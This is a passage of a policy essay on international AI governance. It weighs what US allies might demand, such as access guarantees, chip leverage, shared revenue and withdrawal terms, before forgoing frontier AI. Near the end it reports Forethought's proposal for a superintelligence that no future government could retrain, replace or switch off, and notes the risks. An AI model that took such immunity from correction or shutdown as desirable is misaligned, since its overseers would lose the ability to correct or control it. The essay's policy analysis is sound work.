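Much of this disagreement depends on how long the lead is compared with the time it takes to use it. In the interview with Reed, Leicht gives the example of a new material that an American model discovers a few months before a European one does. If a factory needs 24 months to turn the material into a product, the head start hardly matters, which fits Ding's argument. Forethought's model fits the case where automated factories can build, test and improve the product in weeks. The leader then gets through several versions before anyone else has begun, and it can patent what it finds.

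*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, but warns that a state with a decisive advantage could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy. In that case, a single breakthrough would matter more than growth. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost only 0.4% of American GDP. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, including cyberweapons that could disable a country's infrastructure. Spending ratios are a poor measure of the advantage from such a weapon, since the country that has it may not need a larger budget.

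Nuclear weapons are the main protection against both kinds of gap, because a country needs only a few that can survive an attack. Britain and France could fall far behind in conventional spending and still deter an invasion. That would change if AI made it possible to locate their submarines, a breakthrough that Hendrycks and colleagues consider. Japan, South Korea and Germany gave up the option of building nuclear weapons and rely on American ones instead. If they also gave up frontier AI, they would depend on the United States both for the weapons that make a growth gap less dangerous and for the technology that could close it.

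## Proposed packages of security, access and shared revenue

An ally in that position would want more than a promise of defense before it gave up building frontier AI, and writers on AI governance have proposed several larger bargains. Under Chips for Peace, as O'Keefe describes it, member states would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from nonmembers. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under the agreement, states could import the most advanced AI chips only if they followed agreed safety rules. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to study a deal in which a leader shares technology with a laggard that stops racing.

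Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty that would restrain everyone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want middle powers to build frontier AI together. (The two Abecassises are different people.)

| Proposal | What states give up | What they get | Who enforces it | What they can do if the provider defaults |
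|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Frontier AI that fails common safety rules | Subsidized models, computing capacity, training or cash | National regulators, with inspections and peer review | Leave, and lose the chips too |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Untracked use of advanced chips | The right to import them | An international AI agency and the chip-producing states | Withhold supplies, if they make any |
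| *The IAEA Solution* | The race to transformative AI | Part of the leader's discoveries | The two sides themselves | Resume racing |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chip clusters | The right to own and make AI chips | A technical body under the United States and China | Complain to a council on which the provider has a veto |
| Joint middle-power project | Money, chips, data and staff | Guaranteed access and a share of control | The members | Run the models they own jointly |

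None of the five includes a military guarantee. Scher and colleagues mention "security" as one benefit that might encourage countries to join, but their draft has no article on mutual defense. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a coalition that would assess threats from hostile uses of AI and develop countermeasures. Membership might have given Britain a firmer claim to test American models than the companies' goodwill did, but it would not oblige anyone to fight for Britain.

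### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Benefit-sharing gives other states part of the gains from AI, such as revenue, compute or discounted access to models. Power-sharing gives them a say in how AI is built and used, for example through a vote on whether to release the next model. The two overlap, because a large enough payment that the giver can never take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

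O'Keefe's list consists mostly of benefits: subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Recipients would help design the program. But the main recipients would be countries that would otherwise gain little from AI, especially poorer ones, and the countries that gain most would have to contribute. Japan might therefore have to pay into Chips for Peace.

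A state that gives up its own program has good reason to ask for power as well as a discount, because it could use that program, however weak, without anyone's permission. A 30% discount is worth nothing once the supplier stops selling. In June 2026, Britain needed either a right to be heard before Washington withdrew Mythos or a copy that Washington could not withdraw, rather than cheaper access.

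The United States has equally good reasons to refuse. Belfield models his American-led joint project on the F-35 program. He thinks that deciding by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by financial contribution would each risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to make the main decisions and to notify or consult the others. The computing clusters would be in the United States under American security, though allies would help pay a bill that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

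Members could still complain or leave, which gives them some influence at the start. But in the later stages of Belfield's proposal, chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the shared project. An ally that left then would have no project of its own to return to and might be unable to buy the chips for a new one. An ally should therefore negotiate its voting rights before it merges its program.

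The draft treaty gives most countries even less say. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could admit others. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, so the two powers could lower South Korea's training limit without its consent.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers giving states a mutual veto over developing or deploying AI. States would rarely use the veto, but a lagging state could threaten to use it to persuade a leader to slow down or share technology. Special chips could enforce the veto by blocking a training run until every party had approved it. Washington is unlikely to let ten allies each block its next model, so an ally might have more success asking for a veto only over changes to its own access.

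### Who can punish the provider?

Most of the penalties in these proposals fall on the states that receive AI. Under Chips for Peace, a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Belfield explains that such a threat could work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive. The restrictions would also do little damage elsewhere, since the restricted chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

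The same dependence leaves a compliant importer with little recourse if the United States breaks the deal. O'Keefe recognizes part of this problem and suggests that members may want formal procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states," but he doesn't say what those procedures would be.

Under the draft treaty, any member could file a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, after which the complainant could go to the Executive Council. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States could block a ruling on a complaint that it had stopped a shipment of chips.

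Allies that make chips or chipmaking machines can retaliate if others break their promises, at least for now. The draft treaty would take away much of that power. Members could normally sell one another AI chips, but every transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the council's approval. The Netherlands could not ship an ASML machine to a Taiwanese factory unless both Washington and Beijing agreed. Scher and colleagues propose this rule to stop a country from building up a chip industry and then leaving the treaty, but the Dutch would lose their best means of making others keep their promises.

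### Why sharing technology may work better than paying cash

Stafford and Trager ask what kind of compensation could keep states in a deal that no court can enforce. In their model, two states do research in each period. Discoveries bring immediate benefits but sometimes cause accidents that hurt both sides. The first state to reach transformative AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss.

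A single cash payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Installments have a commitment problem, since the leader will pay only while the laggard could still catch up. Sharing discoveries solves this problem because it keeps the laggard's knowledge growing. The laggard could then resume racing at any time, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share.

In the earlier example of an ally and its protector, the ally would have earned 300 over ten years by building AI alone but only 190 under restraint, because after a year it could no longer restart. If shared technology lets the ally restart whenever it likes and earn 30 a year, the protector can no longer offer it less than 30. If the two split the yearly gain of 100 so that the ally gets 40 and the protector 60, both do better than the 30 and 50 they would earn separately, and the ally receives 400 over the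 decade.

This works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind to give up. When small advances bring more benefit and the final prize is large, the leader will make a deal only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. The second case looks more like 2026. China, which Finke places about seven months behind the United States, might get such an offer. Norway has no frontier program to resume, so it could not threaten the leader.

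Stafford and Trager find that the deal can hold even when neither side can fully observe the other. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it without revealing it. That protection is weaker in AI, because a company can profit from its best model by using it only in-house.

They cite the nuclear bargain as a precedent and credit civilian assistance with helping to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. But Ukraine is an awkward example because it also received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

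### How much could shared revenue pay?

A share of AI companies' revenue is easier to explain to voters than a share of their discoveries, but at present it would not pay for much. Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $44 billion a year in revenue and $2.2 billion in operating profit. A 10% levy on revenue would raise $4.4 billion, twice that profit, so the company would have to raise its prices or cut its research. If it raised prices, customers in allied countries would fund part of the compensation meant for those countries.

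Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea have a combined GDP of roughly $15 trillion. If restraint lowered their growth by half a percentage point, they would lose about $75 billion in the first year, more than Anthropic's entire revenue. If they kept 90% of that growth by buying access, they would lose $7.5 billion, or 17% of Anthropic's revenue. Other AI companies could contribute too, but the loss would grow each year. Shared revenue can therefore supplement a good access deal but not replace it.

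If a few companies captured much of the world's wage bill, a 10% levy might be worth trillions of dollars. But the United States would save trillions by not paying it, and its allies could by then do little in response.

None of the proposals has secured money for compensation. O'Keefe calls funding a persistent problem in arms control and does not solve it. The draft treaty requires the council members to pay the coalition's regular budget, but that money is for running the agreement. Governments have years of experience with work shares and export credit, but they have never tried paying one another to stay out of frontier AI.

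### If everyone stops

The draft treaty is the only one of the five that would restrain every state, including the protector. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because Scher and colleagues estimate that such research cuts the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Without that restriction, a fixed cap would soon allow dangerous models.

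If every country holds back, no gap opens between the ally and its protector, but everyone still loses growth. Suppose two economies would each grow by 2% a year without further AI progress and by 4% with it.

| Arrangement | Ally's economy after ten years, compared with no agreement | Ally's economy relative to the protector's |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ally stops and keeps 90% of the gain | 1.9% smaller | Falls by 1.9% |
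| Only the ally stops and keeps half | 9.2% smaller | Falls by 9.2% |
| Everyone stops and keeps half | 9.2% smaller | No change |
| Everyone stops and keeps none | 17.6% smaller | No change |

An ally with secure access to frontier AI grows more if its protector keeps building, because the ally can buy the results. An ally that expects to lose access, or fears a much stronger protector, has more reason to prefer a universal stop. If China stops too, the ally also needs less protection from China, so the existing guarantee covers more of its security needs.

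Scher and colleagues would object that this leaves out the main benefit. They think a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that stopping would reduce it. An ally that agrees doesn't need much compensation, since stopping makes its own survival more likely. An ally that thinks the danger is remote would see a large economic loss and ask who would pay for it.

Universal restraint would not be entirely equal either. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the treaty, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. American companies could keep selling their best existing models, while countries without such models could never legally train equivalents. Allies would therefore still need terms of access to American models. Open-weight models would be a more reliable fallback than under unequal restraint, because a model a year behind the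 frontier would not fall further behind while the frontier stood still.

The cap would also affect national models. South Korea's Solar Open 2 took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train and Switzerland's Apertus about 6.3 × 10^24, so the treaty would ban any new model trained on that scale. Existing models could have up to 10^23 operations of further training. By the usual rule of thumb, that would let Upstage train Solar on another 1.1 trillion tokens, enough for substantial work on Korean language and norms. But beyond roughly 110 billion tokens, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the work, and the coalition's staff could examine the training data. A hospital that wanted a Korean model so that its patient records stayed under Korean law might object to that oversight.

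Getting such a treaty signed would be hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares proposals for an international AI agency or monopoly to the failed plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945. It suggests that channeling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and propose smaller first steps to build confidence.

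### Securing access with data centers and shares

Forethought has the most detailed plan for an ally that wants to keep its access to frontier AI without building its own. It advises middle powers to demand the same commercial terms that American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. Their main leverage is that the United States needs their help to compete with China.

An ally could begin by inviting AI companies to build secure data centers on its soil in exchange for guaranteed access. The companies would gain customers and some leverage over their own government. The value of the arrangement depends on who controls the chips. Belfield describes a possible safeguard against smuggling in which a chip slows down or stops unless another party keeps sending it a cryptographic certificate. If Washington controlled the certificates, it could switch off a data center in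 Osaka. An ally should insist on controlling them itself, or at least on sharing control.

O'Keefe raises the opposite danger, that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. Any package has to satisfy both sides, and special hardware might make that possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says a leading state could permanently load a model onto another state's secure devices, with no way to take it back. The recipient could use the model in full privacy, while the devices could enforce agreed limits. This would secure access to the current model but not to the next one. The technology is also unproven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a capable government could not secretly defeat, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

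Forethought also suggests buying large stakes in AI companies in return for guarantees of access. The shares would provide little income at current profits, since 10% of Anthropic's profits would be about $220 million a year. They are more useful as insurance against higher prices. If Italy accounts for 3% of a company's sales and Italians own 3% of its shares, Italians receive 3% of any profit the company makes by raising prices, before taxes, which matches their share of what customers paid.

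Shares do not protect against a cutoff, however. A shareholder can't order a company to break American law, and the shares would probably fall in value just when the owner lost access. The US government could also freeze them.

Forethought argues that heavy use of AI may also protect an ally's access, since losing a large customer hurts a company more than losing a small one. This is only partly convincing, because the decision may not be the company's. A government made Anthropic cut off its foreign customers in June 2026, and such an order does more harm to an ally that uses AI everywhere.

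### Chips in exchange for access

Reciprocal dependence is a stronger arrangement for the few countries that can use it. They would supply chips and chipmaking equipment for as long as the United States supplied frontier AI. Forethought argues that this works only if they have another buyer, which means being willing to sell to China, and acknowledges that few politicians would consider that today.

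Allies would feel a breakdown sooner than the United States would. An American company can end a subscription in minutes, while American data centers would keep running for years on the chips they already had. An ally could reduce this difference by holding a copy of a recent model. Britain also has less to withhold than the Netherlands, so it would need the chip-producing countries to act on its behalf.

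An ally that relies on an American military guarantee also risks losing it if it tries to enforce the economic part of the deal. Belfield considers what would happen if allies withheld their chips, researchers and energy from an American project and used them for one of their own. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defense against China, and Washington could threaten to withdraw it. Belfield doubts that these allies could replace that protection themselves or that Britain and France would extend theirs. Some of the proposed packages also rely on threats against data centers to deter states from breaking an agreement.

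If these measures fail to keep middle powers strong, Forethought proposes a second stage. Middle powers would demand that the United States build any superintelligence to refuse to help crush other countries, and perhaps also to ensure those countries equal access to AI. America could still grow richer than everyone else. But the promise would bind the United States only if no future government could retrain, replace or switch off the system. Forethought admits that this would permanently give AI a great deal of power and would be hard to verify.

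### Leaving the agreement

A right to leave is useful to an ally only if the ally can resume building frontier AI. At the rate Leicht estimated for a joint allied model, a 12-month notice period would add $200 billion to the cost of restarting, and a four-month period would add about $67 billion. These figures assume that the protector keeps building. If everyone stopped, the frontier would move much more slowly, so an ally that waited a year would have less to catch up on.

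Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. He considers a scenario in which an outside country acquires enough chips to match the members. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center is four months. In a set of 86 international agreements, nearly three-quarters required longer notice.

The draft treaty requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the state would also have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from using the treaty's benefits to prepare for a race. But an ally that left because the United States had broken a promise would also lose its data centers and end up worse off than if it had never signed. A fairer rule might let a state keep its chips, under continued monitoring, if an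 independent panel found that the provider had defaulted first.

Finke would also give the limits a fixed term, after which a new organization would set conditions for relaxing them. This gives states that are losing growth a date to plan for, but it also gives developers time to prepare for a burst of training on the day the limits expire. For an ally under unequal limits, the term would have to be short, because the ally would have less to bargain with at each renewal.

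### A joint project without restraint

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that would guarantee its members cheap access to the models they build together. Members could share licensing rights equally or in proportion to their contributions. Their differing interests would make it harder for any one government to withhold the technology from the rest. This package shares power more than any of the others and is the only one that requires no restraint.

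The price is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, a small fraction of Leicht's $500 billion over four years. But these figures cover only one run and one cluster, and a company that stays at the frontier pays for several runs, constant experiments and expensive staff. According to the memo, keeping up would probably require significantly more investment.

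It also overstates the talent available to the partnership. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left their home countries long ago for American laboratories. The partnership would have to persuade them to return.

The project would still depend on American chips, but planning it could help even an ally that would rather buy access. The more credible the plan, the more Washington would have to offer in access and decision-making power to persuade the ally to give it up.
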